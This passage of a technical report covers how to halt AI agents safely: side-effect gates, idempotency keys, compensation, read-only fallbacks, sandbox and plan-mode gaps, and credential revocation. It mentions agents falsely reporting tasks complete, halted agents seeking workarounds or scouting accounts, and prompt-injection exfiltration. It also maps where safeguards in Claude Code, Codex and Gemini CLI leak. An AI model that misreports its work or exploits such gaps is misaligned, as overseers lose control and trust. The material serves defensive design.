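The OpenAI Agents SDK sensibly addresses part of this problem by rejecting time limits on tools it cannot interrupt. The developer therefore learns of the limitation while writing the program rather than during an emergency.

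Another possible answer is a durable-execution engine, software that records each completed step in a journal so that an interrupted job can continue where it left off. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, the engine people most often suggest for this. Temporal passed the resume test by returning the recorded result of a completed step instead of running the step again, even after Khan had shut down the program doing the work and started a new one.

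On the other tests, Temporal behaved much like the frameworks. An action running alongside an approval request went ahead during the wait, and a step that overran its time limit still took effect. A blocking step also continued after cancellation unless it sent regular heartbeats, the signals Temporal uses to deliver cancellations. Temporal documents the behaviour for cancellations and timeouts, and it has never claimed that waiting in one branch pauses the others. A journal prevents repeated work, but systems need a separate mechanism to stop work in progress.

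### A gate in front of every side effect

Khan argues that when a framework runs several actions in one step, it can make all of them wait for the approval, let some run without waiting, or have a component outside the step's own schedule authorize each one. Khan built such a component, SoundGate, as a separate program.

Before a tool changes anything, it sends SoundGate the identity of its run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The tool goes ahead only if SoundGate replies with a release. An action that needs approval waits until a person decides. SoundGate blocks any action that a person has rejected or that it has already released. After someone cancels a run, SoundGate blocks all further actions from that run. A worker thread that survives the cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks any payment it attempts.

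In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure in the table for actions that passed through it, and it cut the 215 leaks in live runs to zero. In 20 customer-service tasks, SoundGate also released all 20 legitimate changes that GPT-4o made. Each permission check took a median of 1.1 milliseconds, in tasks that lasted more than half a minute. If the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, so that cancellations survive a crash, the median rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds in Khan's load tests, which is still too short to matter for a payment.

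All of this depends on every side effect passing through the gate, a requirement Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. The code that connects a tool to SoundGate is only 22 lines of Python, but someone has to find every tool in the program that can change something. A forgotten tool bypasses the gate unnoticed. To guard against this, Khan used the operating system to block all network connections from the tools except those to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error. Changes made through shared files or shared memory need separate restrictions.

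The gate is easy to get wrong, even in a small program. Randomised tests and formal checks found two bugs that Khan's ordinary tests had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice. Tools also have to fail closed when they can't reach the gate, so a gate outage halts all changes.

SoundGate can't recall an action it has released. An operator who cancels a run still has to deal with any payments sent just before the cancellation that haven't received a reply, but the run will send no more.

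### Finding out what happened

A call cut off by a halt leaves the same doubt as a call that times out, because the action may or may not have taken effect. Sah and colleagues studied timeouts by running the same tasks with and without a fault in which the service made the change but the network lost the reply. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, completed 84% of the tasks without the fault. Among the tasks they could complete, they recovered from the fault only 47% of the time. When the software simply retried the call, it repeated the action in 53% of trials.

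Idempotency keys are the standard protection. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. To make a payment idempotent, the sender attaches a unique key to the order. If the bank receives a second order with the same key, it returns the result of the first and moves no more money.

Keys work only where the service at the other end supports them. In Sah and colleagues' test, three of the twelve tasks used such a service, and adding keys to those led to full recovery with no repeated actions. Five tasks had neither keys nor any other protection against repetition, and retrying them repeated the action in all 400 trials. A journal on the agent's side reduced repetition only from 53% to 52%, because it could show that the agent had sent a request but not whether the service had acted on it. The harness's log can therefore be used to find which requests to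 check with the bank, but not to confirm their outcome.

An agent that checks the bank account and pays only if the payment isn't there can still pay twice, because the first request may still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models. When the action had already happened and only the reply was missing, the strongest models nearly always checked first, and they repeated the action in just 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same models checked, saw nothing and sent it again in 56% of runs, and the first request then arrived too.

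Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this on its own. Suppose a payment order gets no reply by time *t*₀. In one possible world the network has lost the order. In another, the bank will carry it out at *t*₀ + *δ*. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Until the delayed payment appears in the bank's records, every check gives the same result in both worlds: no payment.
2. An agent that always completes the job in the first world must send the order again by some time *t*₀ + *T*.
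3. If *δ* is longer than *T* plus any lag *λ* in the bank's records, the agent has seen the same evidence in both worlds by then. It therefore sends the order again in the second world too, and the bank pays twice.

Waiting works if the bank guarantees that it will process or drop every order within some time *Δ*. The agent can then wait for *Δ* + *λ* and check once. Few services publish such a limit. In simulations with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, offering keys on every action prevented more duplicates than even an hour of waiting in each run. It reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

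To prepare for a halt, the harness should therefore create the key itself and log it before sending the request, so that whoever resumes the work can use the same key. Services may discard old keys, however, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a retry is no longer safe once its key has expired. If the agent has been off for a week, the operator should check how long the bank stores keys before reusing one.

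The proof applies to people as well. A clerk who checks the account two minutes after a halt and sees no payment should not pay the invoice by hand yet, unless the bank can confirm that the agent's order can no longer go through. The agent's report is also of little help, because in 90% of the runs in which Li's agents repeated an action, they reported that the task was complete.

### Letting the work finish

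Knowing what happened to each call doesn't settle what to do with a half-done task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a hire car and then emails a confirmation. If it stops after booking the hotel, the customer has a flight and a room but no car or confirmation.

The operator can let the task finish, undo what the agent has done, compensate for it, or leave the task to a person. Letting it finish makes sense when little remains to be done and stopping midway would do more harm than finishing, as is usually the case with a half-finished transfer between two accounts.

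Finishing half-done work is much riskier if the agent still has to decide what comes next. The harness can wait for the result of a payment it has already sent without calling the model. But to book a hire car, the model has to choose one using the same context that may have caused the emergency, so an operator who allows this has postponed the halt. A reasonable limit is to complete only calls that the harness had logged before the stop and that are not themselves the suspected harm.

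### Undoing and holding back

Undoing a change usually requires preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a database and, with it, the information needed to reverse the deletion. The paper's system therefore splits every tool into three parts. The first saves whatever the reversal will need, such as a copy of the database. The second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state at any time until the task is final. Emails to outsiders and payments cannot be reversed, so the system marks them as unrecoverable and delays them.

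*POLAR* (2026) describes a related design, STRATUS, which keeps a stack of the actions an agent has taken and uses a separate undo agent to reverse them. This suits repairs to a company's own computers, where most changes can be reversed exactly.

It is safer still to delay external effects until the task is complete. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that records local changes so that it can reverse them, holds back external actions, and checks the whole task before releasing any of them. If the check fails, the system reverses the local changes and blocks the external actions. A halt during such a task is easy to handle because any emails are still in a queue and the harness can discard them.

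When a system holds back an action, the agent has to continue without the real result. In Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, the agent receives a message that its email is queued. This is good enough for an email, but an agent can't plan a trip around a flight it hasn't booked. Atomix therefore makes bookings immediately, cancels them if the task fails, and holds back only the actions it can't reverse.

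Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a workflow that they made fail in five different ways, 100 times each. The agent should not have sent its email in any of these runs. Atomix sent none of the 500 emails. A method that lets every action take effect and tries to compensate afterwards sent 400, and one that restores a saved copy of the run and tries again sent 200. When the task was valid, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix did not succeed by blocking everything. Two older methods also sent no invalid emails, but they needed more code for each tool.

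The result depends on a developer labelling each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails. When Atomix releases two held-back actions, the first can also go out and the second fail. Atomix then records which one went out and passes the problem to the operator.

In a broader test, GPT-4.1 worked on τ-bench's shop tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks with no leftover effects, while six other methods completed between 0% and 7%. Restoring a saved copy and trying again did almost as well as Atomix, with 16 of 30, although the same method had sent 200 emails it should not have. The failure rate was far higher than a working system would have, so the comparison shows which mechanisms cope with failures but gives little indication of how often an agent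 in use would need them. Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote their own simplified versions of the competing methods.

Few agent systems have a way to roll back changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Compensating for what cannot be undone

Compensation is a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund for a charge. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic way to use it in their 1987 database paper *Sagas*. A saga splits a long job into smaller steps and gives each a compensating action. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the finished steps, usually in reverse order. For the holiday, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

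*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to agents. It saves each step's inputs, outputs and context, and records which steps depend on which, so that it can compensate for a step long after the agent that took it has stopped running. This would be useful after a halt, because nobody would have to ask the halted agent what it did. But *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose the compensating tool and fill in its inputs, and the model may get either wrong. This risk is greater after a halt, when the model's judgement may already be in doubt. For payments, developers can avoid it by writing the refund procedure in advance and having the harness take the amount and payment number from the log.

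Compensation can also fail when everyone chooses correctly. A refund is a tool call too, so its reply can get lost, leaving the operator with two payments whose outcomes are unknown. If the original payment is still being processed, the bank may reject the refund because there is nothing to refund yet, and then make the payment. Zhu and colleagues' system does not compensate for a step while another action that depends on it still stands or may yet take effect. Cancelling the hotel, for example, could strand a guest whose airport transfer goes there.

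Some consequences remain even after a successful compensation. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee. A customer who received a false notice has still read it, even if the company deletes the record behind it. Other agents may have updated the same data in the meantime, so restoring an old value would overwrite a correct newer one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of interference as an open problem for systems where several agents work at once.

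Compensation also requires write access. An agent with only read access can't issue a refund or cancel a booking, and neither can the harness if the operator has revoked its credentials too. Under the *Five-Plane* proposal, a company would approve the compensating action together with the original one, so permission to pay an invoice would include permission to reverse the payment if the reason for it turned out to be false. Nobody would then have to seek approval during an emergency, but the compensating action would still need a working credential with write access. It is safer for a separate clean-up program or a member of staff to hold that credential than for the agent whose behavior prompted the halt.

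### Leaving it to a person

Some services offer no way to check or reverse an action, so a person may have to telephone the bank or the hotel to find out things that no tool reports. Zhu and colleagues treat a task left unresolved for this reason as a legitimate result and record it separately from success.

They also tested how often software can avoid handing a task over to a person. In 37 simulated cases with lost replies and partly finished work, their system confirmed completion in 28. It chose between checking, waiting, retrying with a valid key, continuing with unrelated steps, and compensating. Three simpler methods also confirmed 28, so a company can probably start with fixed rules instead of an elaborate planner. All four methods had a complete list of the ways the services might behave. Real operators won't have one and will have to leave more cases to people.

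Language models did worse when they had to work from the evidence themselves. In a separate set of 58 paired tests, two models that ran on local computers confirmed completion in nine without the planner's suggestions, and in 30 of the 58 when the planner suggested each next action. The same software blocked unsafe actions in both conditions, so the improvement came from the suggestions.

Handing over to a person takes time, and they may not answer before a deadline passes. It goes faster if the harness lists the calls with no recorded result, giving each call's key, amount, time sent and receiving service. Joshi has seen harnesses that block a conversation from continuing until someone acknowledges an interrupted turn. That would keep the invoice agent's next run from paying invoice 1042 while a clerk is still on the phone to the bank.

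## Switching the tools to read-only

While the clerk phones the bank, the halted agent could still help by looking up the order behind invoice 1042 or listing the other invoices it had been about to pay. A read-only fallback leaves the agent its lookup tools and removes every tool that can make changes.

A company can block changes in four places: the model's list of tools, a check the harness makes before each call, the operating system's sandbox, and the server that holds the data. These blocks take effect at different speeds and miss different changes, so a company with much at stake will want at least two.

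### The list of tools

The harness sends the model a list of tools with every request, so the simplest change at a halt is to send a shorter list. The invoice agent's next request would include the invoice and order lookups but no payment tool. Shortening the list doesn't stop a payment already sent, or tool calls in a reply the harness has already received.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a user restrict the agent's tools with deny rules. According to Anthropic, a rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a narrower rule leaves the tool visible but blocks matching calls. A rule added while the agent is working applies from the next tool call. In older versions, the user had to wait for the turn to finish, which is too late in an emergency.

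Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, argues that a harness should hide unsafe tools instead of refusing calls to them. A model that sees a dangerous tool can try it, argue for an exception, or look for gaps in the permission rules, and hiding the tool prevents all of these.

When OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, needs a plan, its main agent starts a helper that has only tools for reading. An earlier version switched the main agent itself into a restricted mode, but the agent sometimes failed to switch back and stayed read-only until a person intervened. This was a bug in a planning feature, but an operator wants roughly this behavior from an emergency halt.

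Bui reports design experience and did not measure how often models get around a refusal. The argument also fits OpenDev's planner better than it fits a halted agent, because the planner starts with an empty conversation. The invoice agent's working memory still contains its earlier payments, so it can write another call using the payment tool's name. The harness therefore has to reject calls to tools that are no longer on the list. In OpenDev, the part that runs the tools also blocks writes in plan mode as a second barrier.

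Hiding a tool without explanation may also confuse a model halfway through a task. Bui found that agents fell into error loops when messages recommended tools they didn't have. An agent that loses its payment tool might look for another way to pay. A short message telling it that an operator has suspended all changes is easy to add, but the harness can't rely on the model to obey it.

Removing the file editor achieves very little if the agent keeps a general-purpose tool such as a shell. The agent can use a shell to do nearly anything that the user's account can do.

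### A check at each call

The harness can also check each call just before running it. At a halt the operator changes a rule, and from then on the harness refuses any call that would write, even one in a reply it had already received. This check can be more precise than the tool list, and might, for example, let a shell show the state of a project but not upload changes to it.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs the company's own checking scripts first, then applies deny rules, rules that ask a person, the general permission mode, and allow rules, in that order. A deny rule therefore overrides any allow rule, however specific. In an emergency, the operator can add one broad deny rule without finding every permission granted earlier. However, on machines without a company account or centrally managed settings, an extension that the user installed can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

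Helper agents need the same restriction, because a halted agent could otherwise hand its remaining work to them. When a Claude Code session is in plan mode, which is read-only, its helpers also run in plan mode, even if a developer configured them to accept edits automatically.

The check can only block the writes it detects. Detecting a write is easy for a tool with one purpose, such as a payment, and hard for a shell command, which is a small program. Joshi proposes that a harness approve a shell command only if it can read the command exactly as the shell will. He lists this as unresolved, and his own harness failed the test for it. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always does so for commands longer than 10,000 characters. Anthropic still warns that its command rules are not a security boundary, because they match the text of a command and not everything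 the program may do.

### The sandbox

Joshi separates the permission layer, which determines whether a call may run, from the sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach. At a halt, the harness can switch the sandbox from a profile that allows writing in the project folder to one that allows no writing. The operating system then blocks every write a command attempts, however the model worded the command, and applies the same limits to any program the command starts.

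According to Anthropic's documentation, a change to the permitted folders in Claude Code applies from the next sandboxed command. A command already running keeps its original limits, so the harness still has to kill it.

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex don't cover every tool an agent can use. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while its file tools and MCP servers run outside it. Codex's sandbox also leaves out MCP servers, as Bolin noted, and according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, its read-only profile doesn't cover app connectors or the browser either. If the invoice agent ran on Codex and paid through a connector, switching to the read-only profile would not stop its payments.

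The two products also behave differently when the sandbox fails. If a missing component keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, although a setting makes it exit instead. Codex doesn't run a command whose limits it can't enforce. Claude Code may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, in some modes without anyone's approval, unless the user turns retries off. Claude Code's defaults suit a developer who wants to keep working. A company that relies on the sandbox in an emergency should choose the stricter settings and test them on the machines it uses.

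### The server

The system that holds the data can itself reject writes. A database administrator can revoke the write privileges of the agent's account. The harness can send the agent's queries to a read replica, a copy of the database that accepts no changes from its users. A web service can issue a token whose scope, or list of permitted actions, includes only lookups. An administrator can remount a shared disk as read-only.

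These limits hold whatever goes wrong on the agent's side. They stop a forgotten tool, a helper agent, and the worker threads that Khan found still running after a cancellation, as long as they all use the restricted account.

How quickly they act depends on the system:

- **Database account:** a database normally checks privileges when a statement begins, so a statement that is already running will finish.
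- **Replica:** the switch affects new connections, and the harness has to close the old one.
- **Token:** services usually fix a token's scope when they issue it, so the operator needs a narrower token and has to revoke the old one.
- **Shared disk:** Linux will not remount a disk as read-only while a program has a file on it open for writing, so somebody may have to kill that program first.

Shared accounts are a common obstacle. If the invoice agent logs in to the database as the same user as the payroll system, making that user read-only stops payroll from running. Some databases also let a session reverse its own read-only setting, so removing the privilege is safer than changing the setting. An agent connected to 20 services needs 20 separate changes, and some may be impossible because the service doesn't offer a read-only scope.

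Replicas lag behind the original database, usually by seconds but sometimes by much longer, so an agent that looks up invoice 1042 on a replica may miss a payment recorded just before the halt. As with Li's delayed payment orders, the agent can't conclude that no payment was made just because it finds none.

Most of these problems are much easier to solve before an emergency. The company can give the agent its own account from the start and prepare a second, read-only account for the harness to switch to. At a halt, the harness would first refuse all writes from the next call onward, because that is quickest. It would then switch the agent to the read-only account, so that the restriction no longer depends on the harness.

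### Planning modes as a halt

Coding agents already have read-only modes, though their makers designed most of them for planning, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes before making any. For instance, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced such a mode for Google's coding agent in March.

| Mode | Shell commands | What the agent may still write | How it ends |
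|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code plan mode | Known read-only commands run; a second model or a person reviews the others | A plan | A person approves the plan or switches mode |
| Gemini CLI Plan Mode | None, unless the user adds a rule | Text files in a folder for plans | A person approves the plan or switches mode; in unattended runs, the agent can leave without approval |
| Codex read-only | Run in a sandbox that blocks writes | Whatever a person approves, or nothing if approvals are off | The user chooses other permissions |

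An operator may be unable to switch quickly to one of these modes to stop an agent that is doing damage. In Gemini CLI, the keyboard shortcut that cycles through the modes skips Plan Mode while the agent is working, according to Google's *Plan Mode*. This makes sense for planning, which normally comes before the work.

How the agent leaves read-only mode matters even more. When Gemini CLI runs unattended, it automatically approves the agent's request to leave Plan Mode, then switches to a mode that also approves the agent's later actions. Google does this because an unattended run would otherwise hang while waiting for a person. But a halted agent should wait for a person. If the model can end the restriction by calling a tool, the restriction is just a step in the agent's work and doesn't halt it.

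Claude Code's plan mode has a different gap. Anthropic notes that it does not block edits in terminal sessions where the user has made available a mode that bypasses permission checks. Shell commands in those sessions also run with almost no review. Plan mode is then mostly an instruction to the model, and Munirathinam's experiments showed that such instructions can have little effect once an agent is busy. A smaller problem is that the key combination that normally changes modes approves the plan if somebody presses it while the approval prompt is open.

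Codex comes closer to what is needed after a halt, at least for local commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two forms of its read-only mode. In one, the agent may ask a person to approve an edit, a command or network access. In the other, meant for automated runs, it can only read files and never asks for approval. The second is the better choice after a halt, because tired people may approve requests without checking them, and a request from an agent that has gone wrong may sound reasonable.

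### Tools that describe themselves

All of these methods need someone to identify which tools only read. An MCP server can label its own tools as read-only with an annotation called readOnlyHint. In March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained how far a client, the program that connects to the server, can rely on that annotation.

Four such hints, each true or false, cover whether a tool changes its environment, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If the server's developer leaves them out, the protocol's defaults apply, and the tool is treated as one that writes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

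The server writes its own labels, so it can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. An honest developer can also get a label wrong, or change the tool later and forget to update the label. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling every label a hint, telling clients to distrust hints by default, and letting each client decide how much to rely on hints from familiar servers.

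After a halt, a harness can sensibly use the labels to remove tools from the agent's list, but never to add them. A tool wrongly labeled harmless could destroy the company's data, while a false destructive label only means the agent loses a lookup. Codex similarly requires approval for any connected tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only.

Google's defaults are similarly careful, since Plan Mode asks for a person's approval before using even a read-only MCP tool. But Google's documentation includes a sample rule that skips this step for every tool labeled read-only on any connected server. A user who copies the rule trusts all of those servers to label their tools correctly.

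Model Context Protocol recommends relying on controls such as sandboxes and network limits for safety guarantees. Few people seem to use the stricter options. About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, the closest thing in production to choosing tools by their labels.

### Reads that change something

Even an honest developer may struggle to tell whether their tool only reads data. Programs normally fetch web pages with GET requests, which web standards reserve for retrieving information, but each website's developer decides what a request does. For example, following a link in an email can confirm a booking, cancel a subscription or approve an expense claim.

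The makers of coding agents disagree about how to treat web access in a read-only mode. Bui classes all four of OpenDev's web tools as read-only and safe for planning. One of them loads pages in a full browser engine, which also runs the code on the page. Another opens links in the user's own browser, partly so that the user can see pages that require a login, and requests made there may carry the user's authority. Gemini CLI asks a person before fetching a page in Plan Mode. Another reason for caution is that its fetch tool can reach addresses on the user's own computer and private network, according to Google's *Tools reference*.

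Databases raise the same problem. In SQL, the language most of them use, a query that begins with SELECT retrieves data, but a filter that allows every such query does not make access read-only. A SELECT query can call a function stored in the database that adds or deletes rows. It can also lock the rows it reads, so that other programs have to wait. The database itself can enforce the restriction much more reliably, because it checks what the query does rather than how it begins.

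Some shell commands that look harmless can delete files, run scripts or expose passwords, so Claude Code's list of read-only commands has exceptions. The command *find* searches for files, but can also delete the ones it finds. Moving to another folder and using Git, the version-control program, to check the project there can run scripts stored in that folder. A command that lists running programs can print their settings, which often include passwords. On Windows, opening a file on a network path can send the user's login details to the computer named in the path. According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally asks for approval in all of these cases, but runs the ordinary forms of the same commands without asking.

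An agent can do harm just by reading email. IMAP, the usual protocol for fetching mail from a server, marks a message as read when a program fetches its text, unless the program uses the option to peek. If the invoice agent opens a fraud warning while looking for a confirmation from the bank, the clerk who later checks the inbox for unread messages may never notice the warning.

A workable test for whether a tool is read-only is whether anyone would have to notice or undo something after it runs. A tool that marks a fraud warning as read fails this test. A tool that only adds a log entry passes, which matters because most servers log each request, and a stricter rule against any change would exclude almost every tool. The company can apply the test by running each tool on a copy of the real system and checking what changed. This takes some time for each tool, but an agent should need only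 a few tools after a halt.

### What a read-only agent can still do

An agent that is fully blocked from writing can still read data and send web requests. Each request sends information to whoever runs the website, and the requested address can contain text the agent has just read, so the agent can leak a customer list without changing any records.

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three abilities that make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. As Model Context Protocol explains, models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, so an attacker who controls one web page, email or calendar entry may be able to direct an agent that has all three. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running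 code. Because the risk comes from the combination, whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else the agent can use, and a label on that tool alone can't show this.

At a halt, an agent often has two of the three already, because its working memory holds private data such as invoices, bank details or source code, along with the attacker's instruction if one caused the emergency. Taking away the tools that read private data will not remove what the agent has already read. The harness can still withdraw only the agent's ability to send data out, so a read-only fallback should block outgoing traffic as well as writes.

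The switch to read-only tools should also limit network access. Anthropic warns that an isolated agent can still leak any data it can read if outgoing connections are allowed. Codex turns off network access by default for the commands it runs. OpenAI says its policy for its own staff allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A list of permitted sites helps less if it includes a site where anyone can post. Anthropic gives the example of github.com, where an agent could leave data for an outsider to collect. After a halt, the invoice agent needs access only to the company's own database and perhaps the bank's page for checking payments.

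Secrets are a particular worry because a stolen password gives someone else the write access that the agent has lost. Anthropic gives the example of SSH keys, the files that let a person log in to other computers. An earlier version of its documentation described a sandbox that let commands read the whole computer except certain folders. Switching such a sandbox to read-only doesn't change what commands can read. Both Claude Code and Codex let a user block access to particular files. Codex's cloud service also removes the secrets it used during setup before the agent starts. Under Joshi's rule, a harness should hide the places that store logins from every tool, but he lists this as unresolved too.

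Reading can also cost money. Some cloud databases charge for the amount of data each query scans, many data providers charge for each lookup, and the model costs money every time it runs. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without writing anything. It can also slow a database for other users or use up a daily quota that staff need for their own investigation. A replica protects the main database from the extra load, and capping the number of calls after the halt limits the cost. A few dozen lookups should be enough to find out what happened to one invoice.

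Finally, what the agent reads during the halt may influence it afterwards. Each lookup adds text to its working memory, and if the next run loads that memory, it also loads any planted instruction the agent read. An agent pursuing the wrong goal could also use the halt to find out which accounts are worth trying once it has its tools back. The harness can prevent this by keeping everything the agent reads after the halt out of any conversation a later run might resume.

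### Whether to let it read at all

The obvious alternative is to block all of the agent's tool calls. This is simpler and easier to check, because nobody has to define which calls count as reading. It is also better suited to a suspected attack, since an attacker can steal data with read access alone. If nobody will be watching the agent, there is little to gain from letting it continue.

The argument for read-only access is that people still need information during an emergency. Someone has to find out which payments went through, for example, and the agent's tools are already connected to the systems that record them. Some agents also do useful work that only requires reading data. A customer-service agent that has issued wrong refunds could lose its refund tool and still tell customers when their parcels will arrive. Cutting it off entirely might not be dangerous, but it would leave those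 customers without an answer.

Read access may also make the hand-over more accurate. An agent that has lost all its tools can only describe what its conversation contains, which may be out of date or wrong. With lookups, it can check its account against the bank's records before it reports. The benefit is limited because, as Li found, agents often wrongly report success. The clerk should treat the agent's report as a list of things to check, and use the harness's log as the main record.

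However, most of these benefits don't require the halted agent to do the reading. A member of staff can query the bank, as can a small program that uses no model and looks up every logged call without a recorded result. Either option still allows diagnosis and avoids most of the risk. The halted agent is worth keeping only where its flexibility helps, for example when somebody has to work out from dozens of scattered emails why it paid a particular supplier.

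The invoice agent's access to tools after a halt should depend on the cause. If it stopped because of an ordinary fault, such as a wrong exchange rate, letting it read the company's own records is fairly safe and probably useful. If anyone suspects a planted instruction, or the cause is still unknown, it is better to start by cutting off all tools, since the operator can restore the lookups later but can't recall a leaked customer list.

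### A short list of permitted writes

Blocking every write can do damage. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's orders into a new database table. It puts the shop into maintenance mode so that no orders arrive during the move, then starts copying. A monitor halts it after it has copied 600,000 of the million orders. The old table is intact, so the company has lost no data, but the shop is still closed. A read-only agent can't reopen it, and neither can the harness if it is also read-only.

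It would be worse if the agent had already connected the website to the new table and reopened the shop. The 400,000 orders it hadn't copied would seem to have disappeared. The longer the tools stayed read-only, the more customers might order again or demand refunds, and the harder it would be to return to the old table, because new orders would be going only into the new one.

The halt may also leave rows locked. Databases group changes into transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all, and rows that a transaction has changed usually stay locked until it ends. If the harness blocks all further statements but leaves the connection open, other programs may have to wait for those rows indefinitely. A crude check that allows only lookups could even refuse the statement that cancels the transaction. Closing the connection normally makes the database undo the unfinished transaction,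 but a large move usually consists of many separate transactions, and those already completed are not undone.

The company can avoid this by choosing in advance a few writes to allow after a halt. For the shop, these might be cancelling the open transaction, connecting the website to the old table, and turning off maintenance mode. Connecting the website to the old table is safe only if the new table has received no orders of its own, so the procedure has to check for them first.

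A halted agent could be allowed to write a hand-over note under the kind of rule that planning modes already use. Gemini CLI lets the agent write its plan only as text files in one folder, and if the user chooses a different folder, Google requires it to be inside the project. OpenDev's planner also writes its plan to a scratch folder. OpenAI warns that programs outside the agent's sandbox may later run what the agent has written into scripts or startup files. A plain-text note avoids this problem if it is kept in a folder from which nothing runs and which the harness doesn't load into later conversations.

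Changes to live systems need stricter conditions than notes do:

- An engineer writes and tests the action before the agent starts work, and the model can't alter it.
- The action takes any details it needs from the harness's log, not from the agent's conversation.
- It is idempotent.
- It returns the system to a condition that the staff already know how to operate.
- The permission expires after a set time or a set number of uses.

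"Connect the website to the old table" can meet all of these conditions. A refund procedure written in advance can also go on the list. "Repair the orders table" doesn't qualify because somebody has to decide what the repair involves, and the halted agent shouldn't make that decision.

The list of permitted writes should stay short, because each entry is another way to change something during the halt. Engineers will be tempted to add whatever would have helped in the last incident, but they can judge each candidate by how much harm would follow if the write waited an hour for a person. For example, releasing a lock that blocks every order is probably too urgent to wait, while deleting temporary files can almost always be left until later.

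Some permitted writes should still need a person to start them. The harness can cancel an open transaction automatically, because the database was designed to do that safely. But a person should decide whether to reopen the shop, because the monitor may have halted the agent for corrupting the old table, and in that case it is better to keep the shop closed.

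## Withdrawing credentials and connections

A read-only fallback leaves the agent with some working credentials, and killing its process doesn't cancel any of them. A bank, for example, accepts a payment order from any program or person that presents a valid credential, including a script the agent started, a helper agent or a thief with a copy.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example of an agent whose work continues after it appears to have stopped. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. These signs are accurate, but they don't cover a message the agent had already put in a queue, which a program on another machine then picks up and carries out.

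### Tokens the service checks and tokens it trusts

Many web services give programs access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. An authorization server issues the agent's tokens. The harness sends an access token with each request. When that token expires, the harness can exchange a refresh token, which usually lasts much longer, for a new access token.

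How quickly a company can withdraw an access token depends on how the receiving service checks it. Some tokens are reference numbers that the service looks up with the authorization server each time, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Others are self-contained, carrying the agent's permissions, an expiry time and a digital signature that the service can verify by itself. Unless the service receives notice of a revocation some other way, it will accept a self-contained token until the token expires.

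Suppose a self-contained token lasts an hour and the harness renews it just as it expires. A halt is equally likely to come at any point in that hour, so access continues for up to 60 minutes after the halt, and for 30 on average. In 30 minutes, a script still running that pays an invoice every five seconds could make 360 payments.

The average wait is often longer than that. If the harness renews each token ten minutes early, at least ten minutes remain and the average rises to 35. An agent connected to several services also has several tokens, and the operator has to wait for the last one to expire. If *n* one-hour tokens expire at independent times, the last remains valid for an average of 60 × *n*/(*n* + 1) minutes. The average is 50 minutes for five tokens and 57 for 20, so the operator of an agent with many tokens should plan for the full hour.

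Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but make agents more dependent on the authorization server. The table shows the effect of a ten-minute outage on agents with one self-contained token each, again assuming that they renew only at expiry.

| Token lifetime | Access after a halt, average and longest | Renewals per day | Agents that lose access in the outage | Average working time lost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
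| 60 minutes | 30 and 60 minutes | 24 | 17% | 50 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 and 15 minutes | 96 | 67% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 and 5 minutes | 288 | 100% | 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds and 1 minute | 1,440 | 100% | 9 minutes 30 seconds |

Renewals rarely create a heavy load. A company with 200 agents, each holding five-minute tokens for five services, would make about three renewals a second. Outages that block renewal are a bigger problem. Renewing early protects against them, because an hour-long token renewed at half its life always has at least 30 minutes left when an outage begins. But an agent then keeps its access for an average of 45 minutes after a halt.

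Checking every token with the authorization server makes revocation almost immediate but adds a network request each time. If the service fails closed, an outage at the authorization server stops every agent at once. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls this trade-off acceptable in most cases. That seems right for payments, where a fraction of a second hardly matters. A company could check tokens this way for any action that makes changes and accept self-contained tokens for lookups.

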